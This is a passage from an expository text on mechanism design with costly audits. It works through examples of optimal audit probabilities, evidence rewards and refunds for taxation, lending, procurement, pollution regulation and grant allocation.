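Above that point, the audit refund is worth a(x)(x + τ) on average, where a(x) is the audit probability. The evidence rent has to cover the rest:

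u(e) = x − λ(x) − a(x)(x + τ)

Effort rises again, this time above the efficient level. The agent searches for proof that costs more than the audits it replaces, and the principal pays for this proof because only an honest agent can collect the reward.

Eventually the extra effort becomes so wasteful that a no-evidence refund costs no more. In the very high interval, the principal uses both and balances them against each other. The more rent it pays through evidence, the smaller the no-evidence refund and the less often it has to audit. The lower limit β on the audit probability, which came from the limit on audit refunds, now depends on the agent's effort:

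β(y, e) = the supremum, over all x above y, of (λ(x) − λ(y) − u(e)) / (x + τ)

The evidence rent u(e) reduces the numerator because a liar can't earn it. As the surplus rises, richer agents have less left to hide, so audits become rarer and further effort saves less. Effort therefore falls, which pushes the audit probability back up somewhat. If the principal has enough private funds, as Kattwinkel and Preusser assume, this second effect stays small and the audit probability does not rise overall.

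But the audit probability can stay constant over a range of reports. In one example, the loss function λ has a straight section with a slope of 0.1, and the principal audits all reports between about 0.25 and 0.35 with probability 0.1. Along a straight section, the same agents find several false reports equally tempting.

### A worked case

Kattwinkel and Preusser illustrate the theorem with surpluses between 0 and 1. The agent's search cost is e⁴, auditing with probability a costs 2a², and the principal's private funds are 0.2. The loss function is λ(x) = (1 + x)^0.7 − 1, which they chose for illustration, not because it maximises profit.

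With these costs, the evidence rent is 3e⁴. The most tempted agent for any report above about 0.13 is the richest one, whose loss from lying is λ(1) = 0.6245. For those reports, the audit probability that deters lying in the absence of a no-evidence refund is

α(y) = (0.6245 − y) / (1 − y)

At a surplus of 0.4, for example, α is 0.2245/0.6, or 0.37. The efficient effort solves 4e³ = 2α², which gives e = 0.41. The evidence rent is then 3 × 0.41⁴, or about 0.087. The agent could gain 0.134 by lying, so the audit refund has to supply the remaining 0.048 on average. Since the principal audits with probability 0.37, it pays 0.128 after an audit that confirms the report, well below the limit of 0.6.

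The original paper plots only the audit probability and the effort levels. The figures below were calculated from its formulas, with small differences due to rounding. The boundaries between intervals are at surpluses of about 0.13, 0.35, 0.52 and 0.56.

| Surplus | Interval | Audit probability | Agent's effort | Efficient effort | Gain from lying | Evidence rent | Audit refund, on average | No-evidence refund, on average |
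|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Very low | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | Low | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | Middle | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.134 | 0.087 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 0.55 | High | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.191 | 0.067 | 0.124 | 0 |
| 0.60 | Very high | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.210 | 0.070 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| 0.80 | Very high | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.291 | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.193 |
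| 1.00 | Top | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |

The averages in the last two columns are what an agent without proof can expect. An agent who shows proof receives the same amount plus the reward for evidence.

Effort is similar in the rows for surpluses from 0.05 to 0.60 but varies more between them. It falls to 0.34 at the end of the very low interval, rises to 0.44 at the end of the low one, drops to 0.29 at a surplus of 0.52, rises again to 0.41 by a surplus of 0.56 and then declines to zero. Effort rises steeply in the high interval because the audit probability is dropping fast while the rent keeps growing.

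The costs explain the switches between instruments. Suppose the principal pays one more unit of rent through the evidence reward and keeps the audit probability fixed. At a surplus of 0.05, this saves one unit in searches and audits, so the principal breaks even and raises the reward no further. At 0.20 it saves 0.51 units, which makes the evidence reward worthwhile if the principal owes the rent anyway. At 0.40 it saves nothing, so the audit refund is just as good.

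At a surplus of 0.55, an extra unit of evidence rent wastes 0.25. A no-evidence refund would be worse, because the additional audits would cost 0.34 per unit of rent. At a surplus of 0.60, each instrument wastes 0.28 per unit of rent, and the principal uses both.

If the principal asked the agent with 0.55 for an effort of only 0.24, which looks efficient at the current audit probability, and made up the rent with a no-evidence refund, it would have to audit 21% of the agents who show no proof instead of 17%. Its profit from this agent would fall from 0.303 to 0.287.

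The principal's profit rises with the surplus, as the theorem predicts, from a loss of 0.51 on an agent who owns 0.05 to a gain of 0.34 on one who owns 0.60. Auditing with certainty would cost 2 here, twice what the richest agent owns, so even random audits of poor agents cost far more than those agents can pay.

The agent's evidence helps most where audits are most frequent. If only the principal could obtain proof and its loss function stayed the same, its profit would be lower by 0.22 at a surplus of 0.05, by 0.09 at 0.40 and by 0.03 at 0.60. The principal would also start to need no-evidence refunds at a surplus of about 0.50 instead of 0.56. The changes of direction at high surplus therefore matter less for profit than the saving on audits at low surplus.

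Larger private funds would change the upper intervals. With private funds of 10, the audit refund could cover the rent up to a surplus of about 0.62, and the high interval would almost disappear. Kattwinkel and Preusser show that, in general, a principal with very large private funds pays for honesty through audit refunds and uses the reward for evidence almost only to save on audits. The very high interval may survive, but its audit probability would be close to zero.

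The private funds of 0.2 are smaller than the theorem assumes. Kattwinkel and Preusser require enough money to pay an agent to find proof with certainty, which would take a reward of 4 here. The shortage matters only for agents who own less than about 0.015, because the principal can't afford the reward it would like to offer them. With scarcer funds, the limit would bind for more agents. Effort would then rise with the surplus at the lowest surplus levels, because agents who pay more in advance can receive a larger reward.

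### Improving a contract one report at a time

The theorem describes tight contracts, but a principal may start from one that isn't tight. Kattwinkel and Preusser's algorithm turns any contract that satisfies the incentive constraints into a tight one in four steps.

1. For each surplus, calculate what an agent would lose by telling the best available lie under the existing contract. If a richer agent would lose less than some poorer one, raise the richer agent's figure to match. The results are the target losses.
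2. Keep the audit probabilities and the agent's effort as they are, and choose the cheapest refunds for each report. An honest agent must lose no more than the target, a richer agent who makes this report must lose at least their own target, and the agent must still want to make the same effort.
3. Recalculate what each agent would lose by lying, given the new no-evidence refunds. For this calculation, let agents overstate their surplus as well. The result is a loss function that rises with the surplus and never gets steeper.
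4. For each report, choose the audit probability, the effort and all three payments again to maximise the profit from that type, subject to the new loss function.

The debt contract that pays a premium to everyone who meets the face value illustrates the early steps. Suppose the face value is 6 and the premium is 1. An agent who owns 5.5 would lose all of it by lying, but an agent who owns 8 would lose only 5 by claiming to own 7. The first step raises the richer agent's target to 6. The second removes the premium, since an honest agent with 8 can now pay 6. The third confirms that anyone who owns more than 6 would lose at least 6 by lying, and the fourth adds the relief clause.

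In the second and fourth steps, the principal can treat each report separately. Once the loss function is fixed, the conditions for a payment of 60 involve only the terms attached to that payment. The agent with 60 must be willing to make it honestly, and richer agents must not be too tempted to make it instead. This greatly simplifies a problem in which an agent's best lie may be far from the truth.

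The procedure can't lower profit, because the principal can always keep terms at least as good as the old ones. Proving that one run is enough is harder. Making lying less attractive for one type might allow a new improvement for another, and a second run would then raise profit again. Kattwinkel and Preusser prove that the first three steps rule this out.

A principal with no existing contract can skip to the fourth step, starting with any function that could be the loss function of an efficient audit-only contract. This step produces a tight contract, and every tight contract can be produced this way. The worked case above comes from such a calculation.

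The latest abstract on Preusser's website gives the procedure more prominence. It describes a technique of "locally reforming existing mechanisms" that also applies to related problems in which a principal has several instruments.

### A flat tax with flat audits

Suppose a tax authority uses the procedure when it has private funds of 1, citizens own between 0 and 10, and the cost functions are those of the worked case. It audits half of all payments, whatever their size, and returns half of each honest payment, whether or not it was audited. It offers nothing for evidence.

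This contract keeps people honest because a citizen who owns 10 and advances nothing loses all 10 half of the time, for an average loss of 5, the same amount they would pay by being honest. The authority collects half of everyone's wealth and spends 0.5 per citizen on audits.

The first three steps make no substantive difference here, since every citizen would already lose half of their wealth by lying. The fourth step keeps the tax the same but changes almost everything about how the authority collects it.

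| Wealth | Audit probability (previously 50%) | Chance that the citizen finds proof | Refund after a confirming audit | Refund without evidence | Authority's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 31% | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 38% | 41% | 2.43 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 27% | 35% | 5 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 18% | 27% | 7 | 2.10 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 9% | 16% | 9 | 3.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | none | 5 | 0.50 |

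If all levels of wealth are equally common, the authority's average profit rises from 2.00 to about 2.40. After search costs, each citizen still keeps half of their wealth on average, and the very poorest gain a little from the reward for evidence. The authority's gain comes entirely from spending less on searches and audits, whose average cost, including the extra rent for the poorest, falls from 0.50 to about 0.10.

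Much of the saving comes from auditing high payments less often, as Border and Sobel already recommend. The authority audited payments of 8 so often only because it had not considered whom those audits deterred. A citizen who owns 8 or more has little left to hide after advancing 8, so a 9% chance of losing everything is enough to deter hiding it when honest citizens get half of their money back.

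For citizens of moderate wealth, Kattwinkel and Preusser suggest testing whether a reward for evidence would save more on audits than it costs. In the example, it does. A citizen who owns 2 finds proof 41% of the time, so the authority has to consider an audit only in the other 59% of cases.

The recommendation for wealthy citizens is a substantial refund for proof, even when the proof costs more than the audits it saves, because the refund also rewards honesty. This makes little difference in the flat-tax example. A citizen who owns 8 must keep 4, and the evidence rent supplies only about 0.002 of it. The high interval, where additional rent comes from evidence alone, is a narrow band around a wealth of 2.5.

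In the worked case, finding proof with certainty costs the agent 1, as much as the richest agent owns, so the reward for evidence can make up a noticeable share of the rent. But when the richest citizen owns ten times the cost of certain proof, the evidence rent is too small to matter next to the tax. Accountants' fees are usually a small fraction of a large fortune, so a real authority would probably pay wealthy citizens mostly through audit refunds and plain tax reductions.

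An authority would also need to know how much citizens spend on finding proof, because the reward that produces a given effort depends on that cost. It may not have this information. Citizens must also believe that the authority will pay 9 to someone who advanced 8 and passed an audit. If they doubt it, the refund without evidence has to be larger and the audits more frequent.

The procedure finds the cheapest way to collect half of everyone's wealth, but it doesn't determine whether half is the right amount. A higher tax on the rich requires more audits of the poor, and whether the increase is worthwhile depends on how many citizens have each level of wealth.

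## How the set of possible types changes the optimal contract

How much the principal should take from each type depends on which surpluses are possible and how many agents have each. If an audit has a fixed cost and only two surpluses are possible, a profit-maximising principal gains nothing from random audits. But if surpluses can take any value in a continuous range, every optimal contract uses random audits under Kattwinkel and Preusser's assumptions.

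### Two types

Suppose poor agents own xL, rich agents own xH, a share p of agents are rich, and only the principal can obtain proof, at a cost of k per audit. The principal never audits a high report, because no agent owns more than xH. It only has to choose the probability a of auditing a low report.

The principal takes everything from the poor. A rich agent who claims to be poor loses xH if audited and xL otherwise, which averages xL + a(xH − xL), and the principal can charge an honest rich agent exactly that much. The expected profit is therefore

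xL + a × [p(xH − xL) − (1 − p)k]

Raising the audit probability always changes profit at the same rate, the amount in square brackets. If that amount is positive, the principal should audit every low report, and if it is negative, none. So the principal audits with certainty when

p(xH − xL) > (1 − p)k

The left side is the extra money that certain audits bring in from the rich, and the right side is what it costs to audit the poor.

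Suppose agents own 1 or 3 with equal probability, an audit costs 1, and the principal audits a report of 1 with probability a. The principal's expected profit is then 1 + a/2, so the best contract is to audit every report of 1 and take everything the agents own, which yields 1.5 and leaves no rent. If only a quarter of the agents own 3, expected profit is 1 − a/4, so the principal audits nobody, charges everyone 1 and leaves each rich agent a rent of 2. Full auditing is best if more than a third of the agents are rich, and no auditing if fewer are. At exactly a third, every audit probability gives the same profit.

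This all-or-nothing answer applies to a principal who wants the highest profit. A lender in a competitive market needs only to recover the loan. If half of the projects return 3 and the lender has to recover 1.25 after audit costs, it can ask for 2 and audit half of the defaults, which leaves borrowers with 0.5 on average. If it audited every default, the repayment would have to be 2.5 and borrowers would keep only 0.25. Border and Sobel prove more generally that when a fixed charge falls between two possible wealth levels, the principal in an efficient contract randomly audits reports of the lower level.

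### Why agents just below the richest matter

Kattwinkel and Preusser prove that when the agent can also search for proof, every type keeps a positive rent under the optimal contract, the principal never audits any report with certainty, and debt is never optimal, even with a relief clause. Their main condition is that the richest possible type alone makes up a negligible share of the population.

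Unusually, every type earns a rent. When a contract relies on audits alone, the poorest agents keep nothing, which Border and Sobel call an unpleasant consequence. But poor agents who can search for proof earn at least an evidence rent.

The proof has four main ideas.

1. The richest agent keeps something. To take everything from this agent, the principal would have to audit every lower report with certainty, which amounts to a debt contract with a face value equal to the highest possible surplus. Lowering the face value by a small amount ε loses at most ε from each agent whose surplus lies within ε of the top. Apart from the very richest, all of these agents used to default, and the principal now saves the whole cost of their defaults. When ε is smaller than the cost of a default, profit rises.
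2. The principal audits every report except the highest with some probability. The first bit of audit probability costs almost nothing, and it lets the principal collect more from richer agents who might send that report.
3. Every agent whose report may face an audit searches for proof. The first bit of searching also costs almost nothing and saves some audits, so the principal offers a reward for it, and the agent earns an evidence rent.
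4. Certain audits are then excessive, because every honest agent has something to lose by lying. Suppose the richest agent owns 10 and every honest agent keeps at least 0.1. A 1% chance of escaping an audit is worth at most 0.1 to any liar, so the principal can skip one audit in a hundred without tempting anyone.

With two types, the first step fails. If agents own 1 or 3, lowering the face value from 3 to 2.9 collects 0.1 less from each rich agent and prevents no defaults, because nobody owns an amount between 2.9 and 3. The optimal contract may therefore take everything the rich own, and then the fourth step fails too.

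Auditing with certainty can therefore still be optimal even when the agent supplies evidence. Suppose three quarters of the agents own 3 and the rest own 1, auditing with probability a costs 2a², and searching for proof with success probability e costs e⁴. The principal does best to audit every poor agent who shows no proof. Poor agents find proof half of the time and keep an average evidence rent of 0.19, while rich agents keep nothing. The profit is 2.19 per agent.

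A lump at the top is not enough to make auditing with certainty optimal again. Suppose the principal can again use only audits, at a fixed cost of 1 each, and that half of the agents own 3 while the others own amounts spread evenly between 1 and 3. The best debt contract has a face value of 3 and makes 2.00. Lowering the face value to 2.9 cuts the profit to 1.97, so the first step of the proof fails here as well. But the principal can do better with random audits. If it leaves the richest agents a rent of 0.1, it can audit a report of y with probability 1 − 0.1/(3 − y). This probability is 95% for a report of 1, 90% for a report of 2 and 50% for a report of 2.8. The principal saves about 0.10 per agent on audits and pays 0.075 in rents, which raises the profit to 2.02.

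The saving comes largely from reports close to the top, where a small rent replaces a large share of the audits, so the type space has to contain agents who make such reports. With two types, the gap below the top is wide, and a rent of 0.1 for agents with wealth 3 cuts the audits of reports of 1 by only 5%. In the three-wealth example, agents with wealth 2 are close enough to the top to make random audits worthwhile. Kattwinkel and Preusser describe their condition as a minimal requirement of richness, which in economic terms means that some agents own slightly less than the richest.

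A model with two types is the easiest to teach, but it can thus mislead. It suggests that a principal should either trust all low reports or audit all of them. That may be good advice for a venture that either succeeds or fails, but not for a tax authority, because citizens' wealth varies continuously.

### The lies that bind

In the three-wealth example, the richest agents were as tempted to claim 1 as to claim 2. Kattwinkel and Preusser find similar temptations throughout the optimal contract. For each report y, except at the two ends of the range, there is an agent who owns distinctly more than y and whose best lie is y. They write x̂(y) for this agent's surplus.

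Small lies are unattractive because an agent who hides a little gains little by escaping an audit, but still loses everything if the principal finds out. Very large lies are also unattractive, because the principal audits the lowest reports so often.

The contract from earlier with surpluses between 1 and 3 and the loss function x − (x − 1)²/4 shows both effects. Consider an agent who owns 2:

- Reporting 1.8 would let this agent keep 0.2 with probability 0.8, which is worth 0.16.
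- Reporting 1.5 would let them keep 0.5 with probability 0.5, which is worth 0.25.
- Reporting 1.2 would let them keep 0.8 with probability 0.2, which is worth 0.16 again.

Telling the truth is worth 0.25 to the agent, so the only lie that is as good is a report halfway between the true value and the bottom of the range. In the same contract, a report of 1.2 is most tempting to an agent with 1.4, and a report of 1.8 is most tempting to an agent with 2.6.

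In general, x̂(y) rises with y, because agents with more to lose prefer lies that the principal audits less often.

Border and Sobel describe one case in which the constraints against neighbouring lies do bind, where the principal can't promise refunds and takes everything after every audit. This is also the case in which random audits gain nothing.

### Balancing audits against rents

Changing the audit probability for one report affects agents some distance up the range of types. The principal can leave these richer agents one more unit of rent, which makes them less willing to lie, and then audit the poorer report less often. At the optimum, the savings on audits equal the cost of the extra rent.

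Take a report y that the principal audits with probability 0.3, and suppose that an audit probability of a costs 2a², honest agents with y find proof 40% of the time, and the most tempted agent owns 0.5 more than y. If the principal leaves that richer agent another 0.01, it can cut the audit probability by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The cut saves about 0.014 on each agent who owns y, counting only the 60% who show no proof. If there are equally many agents of both kinds and the rent costs the principal no more than its face value, the change is worthwhile. The principal should keep going until the audit probability has fallen to about 0.21, where the saving and the rent are equal. If there were twice as many agents with y as there are tempted agents, it should go down to about 0.10. (Both figures hold the search effort fixed.)

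Kattwinkel and Preusser turn this into an exact condition. Write C(a) for the cost of auditing with probability a, e for the agent's search effort, c(e) for its cost and u(e) for the evidence rent. As long as the audit refund for y is below its limit, the saving at y per unit of rent left to the richer agent is

I(y) = (1 − e(y)) × C′(a(y)) / (x̂(y) − y)

The principal pays the extra rent by raising the richer agent's reward for proof, which also changes how much the two sides spend on evidence about that agent. The change in this spending per unit of rent is

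D(x) = (c′(e(x)) − C(a(x))) / u′(e(x))

so the whole cost of a unit of rent is 1 + D(x). When effort is efficient, D is zero and a unit of rent costs one unit. When effort is too low, D is negative and the rent is cheaper, because the extra searching saves more than it costs. When effort is too high, D is positive.

If f(x) is the density of agents at surplus x, the balance is

I(y) × f(y) = (1 + D(x̂(y))) × f(x̂(y)) × x̂′(y)

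The factor x̂′(y) accounts for the fact that the richer agents tempted by a narrow band of reports around y may form a wider or narrower band than the reports do. In the original, the condition equates totals over bands of types, which also covers contracts where several reports share one audit probability and so equally tempt the same group of richer agents.

The saving I(y) is smaller for high reports. Once the audit refund has reached its limit, fewer audits also mean that honest agents with y receive less. If a larger reward for proof makes up the difference, the waste from the additional searching comes off the saving. If a no-evidence refund does, I(y) becomes

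(1 − e(y)) × C′(a(y)) / (x̂(y) + τ)

where τ is the principal's private funds. Dividing by x̂(y) + τ instead of x̂(y) − y shrinks the saving, since each unit of rent now replaces fewer audits.

The two-type rule is a special case of this trade-off. Each unit of rent for the rich costs the principal p on average and saves (1 − p)k/(xH − xL) on audits of the poor. With a fixed cost per audit, neither amount depends on how often the principal audits, so whichever is larger stays larger, and the principal either always audits the poor or never does.

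The balance condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal contract, and it requires the distribution of types to have a density and no gaps. A tax authority could use the condition to check an existing policy if it knew which richer citizens would be tempted to submit each report. This is harder to determine than how much a report's own sender owes.

If agents become richer across the board, meaning that a larger share of them exceeds any given level of wealth, the principal's revenue after audit costs rises. Border and Sobel derive this from the facts that richer agents pay more and face fewer audits, so the principal gains even if it leaves the contract unchanged.

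### What each assumption contributes

Kattwinkel and Preusser assume that the first bit of effort costs either side almost nothing and that each further bit costs more. Border and Sobel, like Chander and Wilde, instead make the cost of auditing proportional to the audit probability and allow only the principal to obtain evidence. Neither pair can rule out auditing with certainty, and Border and Sobel know of no simple condition that guarantees random audits.

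A small example separates the effects of the two differences. Suppose 20% of agents own 1, 60% own 3 and 20% own 4. Auditing a report with certainty costs 1 in every row of the table. In the first row, the cost is proportional to the audit probability a. In the second, it is a², so auditing with a low probability is very cheap. The third row adds agents who can search for proof at a cost of e⁴.

| Setting | Audit probability, report of 1 | Audit probability, report of 3 | Rent, agent with 1 | Rent, agent with 3 | Rent, agent with 4 | Profit |
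|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional audit cost, no agent evidence | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.40 |
| Audit cost a², no agent evidence | 100% | 17% | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 2.42 |
| Audit cost a², agent can search | 99.94% | 19% | 0.07 | 0.001 | 0.81 | 2.48 |

The first contract is plain debt with a face value of 3, and no random contract does better. Auditing reports of 3 would bring in more from agents who have 4, but there are too few of them to justify the cost. Auditing fewer reports of 1 would save little and would force the principal to leave a rent to the 60% of agents who have 3.

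When rare audits are cheap, the optimal contract loses the flat part of the debt contract. The principal now audits reports of 3 occasionally, because the first few audits cost less than the extra money they bring in from agents with 4. It still audits every report of 1, because agents with 3 keep nothing by being honest, so any chance of escaping an audit would tempt them to report 1.

Only the agent's evidence removes certain audits. Agents with 3 now face a small chance of an audit, so the principal pays them a little to search for proof. The resulting rent of 0.001 deters them from a lie that fails 99.94% of the time. The theorem does not cover this population because a positive share of agents have the highest value, 4, but these agents still keep a rent and the rest of the argument holds.

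For a population like this one, the theorem is therefore correct but weak in practice. A principal who audited all reports of 1 instead of 99.94% of them would lose almost nothing. The theorem rules out an audit probability of exactly one but doesn't establish how far below one the best probability lies. The result that rents are positive is weak in the same way, since a rent of 0.001 for an agent who owns 3 is barely distinguishable from zero.

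The poorest would again keep nothing if every bit of searching cost the same, since there would be no evidence rent. They would also keep nothing if even the first bit of searching cost more than the audits it would save, because the principal would then ask for no search.

#### Private funds

The principal needs enough money to pay for proof. Kattwinkel and Preusser work out an example in which surpluses lie between 0 and 1 and the principal has private funds of only 0.07. The limit on refunds binds for agents who own less than about 0.02. The poorest agent finds proof 26% of the time, rather than the 31% the principal would have liked. The limit hardly changes the contract, and even the poorest agent still earns a rent. If the principal had no private funds, an agent who owned nothing would earn no rent, because there would be no money to pay the reward.

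Kattwinkel and Preusser also assume that guaranteeing proof costs so much that the principal never wants it. Without this assumption, it might be worthwhile for some agents to find proof every time. No honest agent would then lack proof, so the principal could threaten to audit anyone without it with certainty, at no cost, and ruling out such audits would no longer matter much.

#### Searching at the same time

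The order of the searches matters more than the size of the funds. If the principal and the agent must search at the same time, the agent's proof saves no audits. Kattwinkel and Preusser expect that the poorest agents would then make no effort. They conjecture that above a certain surplus, effort would rise at first and then fall again for the richest agents. Their numerical example fits this pattern, but they have not proved it.

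If the conjecture is right, the poorest agents earn no evidence rent, so it is no longer true that every agent keeps something. The principal may also go back to auditing some reports with certainty. In the population with surpluses of 1, 3 and 4, paying for proof would gain the principal nothing if both sides searched at once. The best contract would be the one in the second row of the table, under which the principal audits every report of 1 and only agents with 4 keep a rent.

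## Paying the rent in output or decisions instead of refunds

In the surplus problem, the amount to divide is fixed. But a buyer can also choose how much to order from a supplier, and a regulator or funding agency can choose what to permit or approve. These choices affect what an agent gains by lying, so they can partly replace audits and refunds.

### Ordering less to pay less rent

The standard model of procurement and regulation has no audits. Each unit costs the supplier θ to produce, and only the supplier knows θ. By the revelation principle, the buyer only needs to ask for the cost and set a quantity q(θ) and a payment for each answer.

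A supplier with a cost of 0.30 can claim 0.31 and keep an extra 0.01 on every unit. Its rent must therefore exceed that of a supplier with a cost of 0.31 by about 0.01 times the latter's output. The highest-cost supplier earns no rent, so adding up these steps gives

rent of type θ = ∫ q(s) ds, taken from s = θ to the highest possible cost

Each unit that the buyer orders from an expensive supplier thus raises the rent of every cheaper one. Let V(q) be the value of q units to the buyer, F(θ) the share of suppliers with costs below θ, and f(θ) the density at θ. One more unit from suppliers with cost θ earns the buyer V′(q) − θ on each of them, but it also raises the rent of the share F(θ). The two effects balance when

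V′(q) = θ + F(θ)/f(θ)

Suppose the cost θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and V(q) = q − q²/2. The efficient output is 1 − θ, where the last unit is worth what it costs. Here F(θ)/f(θ) = θ, so the buyer orders only 1 − 2θ, and nothing from suppliers with costs above 1/2. The rent of a supplier with zero cost falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

The efficient quantities would leave the buyer with no profit on average, because the gains from trade and the rents both average 1/6. The smaller orders raise the buyer's profit to 1/12 but destroy a quarter of the gains from trade.

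### Adding audits to the order

In *Mechanism Design with Costly Inspection*, Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann (2024) let the buyer pay for an audit that reveals the supplier's cost before production. The supplier can walk away from any deal that does not cover its cost, so a supplier caught lying gets a payoff of zero at worst.

In the best contract, an unaudited supplier receives exactly the cost it has claimed. The whole rent comes as a bonus after an audit that confirms the claim. This is the audit refund again, and the reason for it is the same: a liar can't collect it. A supplier with cost θ who claims a higher cost t gains on average

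(1 − a(t)) × q(t) × (t − θ)

where a(t) is the audit probability. The rent of type θ is the largest value of this expression over all false claims.

A tiny exaggeration now gains almost nothing, because the unaudited payment contains no rent, so the tempting lies are some distance from the truth, as in the surplus problem. Removing rent from the unaudited payment reduces the supplier's rent even if audits are very rare. Suppose the buyer in the example orders the efficient quantities and audits one claim in a hundred. The best supplier's most profitable lie is to claim a cost of 0.5, which brings an order of 0.5 and a gain of 0.25 if there is no audit. Its rent is just under 1/4 instead of 1/2.

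Paying that rent requires a bonus of almost 25, about a hundred times the rent. Border and Sobel rule out such large bonuses by capping rewards, while Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann assume a small minimum probability of an audit.

The table shows the limit as audits become so rare that their cost is negligible. The last row applies Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann's equations to the example with a cost of 0.2 per audit, which is too high for the buyer to audit more than the minimum.

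| Contract | Best supplier's rent | Average rent | Gains from trade lost | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits, efficient output | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| No audits, reduced output | 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| Rare audits, efficient output | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Rare audits, reduced output | 0.15 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.115 |

Rare audits with efficient output earn the buyer as much as the standard contract without forgoing any gains from trade. The buyer can raise profit further by ordering less, but cuts orders by less than in the standard contract. A supplier with a cost of 0.5, who gets no order under that contract, delivers about 0.22 with audits.

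Suppliers with costs below 0.19 deliver the efficient quantity. Even the lowest-cost supplier would rather claim a cost of 0.19 than anything lower, so no one wants to imitate these suppliers, and cutting their orders would not reduce any rent. In the standard contract, only the lowest-cost supplier delivers the efficient quantity.

When audits are cheap enough, Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann find three cost regions:

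- Low-cost suppliers deliver the efficient quantity and face only the minimum audit probability.
- Intermediate suppliers also face the minimum, but they get smaller orders if there is no audit.
- High-cost suppliers get smaller orders if there is no audit, and face more frequent audits.

The buyer cuts orders before adding audits because the last unit of an efficient order is worth barely more than it costs to make, so the buyer loses almost nothing by making a small cut. In one example, suppliers' costs run from 1 to 2 and the minimum audit probability is 10%. Orders fall below the efficient level once a supplier's cost exceeds 1.38, and the audit probability rises above the minimum once it exceeds 1.64. The supplier with the highest cost faces an audit with probability 64% and delivers two thirds of the efficient quantity if there is no audit. Every supplier delivers the efficient quantity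 after an audit that confirms its claim, since a supplier who lied would fail the audit.

The buyer never audits a claim with certainty. The audit probability doesn't always rise with the claimed cost, because a very expensive supplier may get such a small order that few others would want to imitate it. This differs from the surplus problem, where lower reported wealth always means a higher audit probability.

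David Baron and David Besanko's earlier model of regulation with audits did not allow a bonus for honest firms. Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann show that an optimal contract always needs one. In terms of the surplus problem, their buyer has unlimited private funds, so the audit refund never reaches a limit and the buyer doesn't need a no-evidence refund.

A seller can reward honesty even when the check comes after the sale. *Distributionally Robust Auction Design with Deferred Inspection* (Bayrak and Bichler, 2025) builds on a model by Alaei and colleagues in which a buyer deposits his bid, and a higher bid gives him a better chance of getting the good. The seller later learns, at no cost, what the good was worth to the buyer, and returns part of the deposit if the bid was honest. If the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the seller earns about 0.38, compared with 0.25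 from the best fixed price.

That contract requires the seller to know how common each value is. Bayrak and Bichler design a contract for a seller who knows only the range of values and bounds on their average. In their test, the true distribution mixes a uniform distribution with a worst case. Their contract does better than the one designed for the uniform distribution once the worst case has a weight of about a third.

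### Rewards without money

A regulator often can't pay firms for honesty, but it can relax a rule. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies a regulator who sets a pollution limit for a firm. The firm's type is the strictest limit under which it would still operate, and a clean firm would like to pass for a dirty one. The paper starts with a regulator who can commit to everything, then weakens that commitment.

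The cleanest firms all get the same limit and no audit. Firms in the middle face random audits, and if an audit confirms a firm's claim, that firm gets a looser limit than an unaudited one. The dirtiest firms get a limit so strict that they shut down. Any of the three groups may be empty.

Clean firms correspond to rich agents in the surplus problem because they have the most to hide, and like rich agents they receive their rent without an audit. Middling firms correspond to agents of modest means, who face random audits and get a reward for passing. The correspondence fails in two places.

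First, the order of the rewards changes. Each extra dollar of refund costs the principal the same, so the principal raises the audit refund to its maximum before paying anything without evidence. But each further relaxation of a pollution limit does more damage and helps the firm less than the last, so the regulator spreads the reward. Even an unaudited firm in the middle group gets a looser limit than the regulator would choose if it knew the firm's type. An audited firm gets a still looser limit, because no liar can claim the extra relaxation. The rising damage also keeps rewards finite without a cap or a minimum audit probability.

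The second is the exclusion of the dirtiest firms. The regulator can avoid auditing firms that report being the dirtiest by setting them a limit too strict to accept, since a clean firm then gains nothing by making the same report. A tax authority can't do this, because richer citizens would still be tempted to claim they own almost nothing unless it audited those claims.

### A chance of approval as the rent

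When a principal can only approve or reject, the rent is a chance of approval. Suppose applicants for a grant all want it equally, and the principal can audit a claim before approving it. Let P(t) be the probability that an honest applicant with claim t is approved, and let P₀ be the lowest value of P(t) across all claims. The principal only needs to audit claims it is about to approve, because a rejected applicant has nothing to lose.

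If the principal audits a share a(t) of these approvals, a liar who claims t succeeds with probability P(t) × (1 − a(t)). The applicant with the most reason to lie is the one whose honest chance is P₀. Honesty is a best response for everyone if

a(t) ≥ 1 − P₀/P(t)

If the principal approves 20% of weak claims and 80% of strong ones, it has to audit three quarters of the strong claims it would approve. Raising the approval rate for weak claims to 40% reduces the audited share to one half. If the principal never approves weak claims, it has to audit every strong claim it would approve.

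The rent therefore goes to the weakest applicants, who want the grant as much as anyone else and lose less by being caught. In the audit-only surplus problem, by contrast, the poorest agents get none because they have little to gain by hiding money.

In Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, a principal has one object to allocate among several candidates and gives all of this rent to one of them, the favoured agent. The favoured agent gets the object without an audit if every other candidate reports a value below a threshold. Otherwise, the principal audits the candidate with the highest report, who gets the object if the audit confirms that report.

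Suppose the favoured agent has one rival, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.5. The favoured agent gets the object half of the time even with a worthless claim. With a claim of 0.8, they get it 80 times out of 100, and the principal audits them first in 30 of those 80 cases, which is the share 1 − 0.5/0.8 from the formula. The rival never gets the object with a weak claim, so the principal always audits the rival before awarding it to them.

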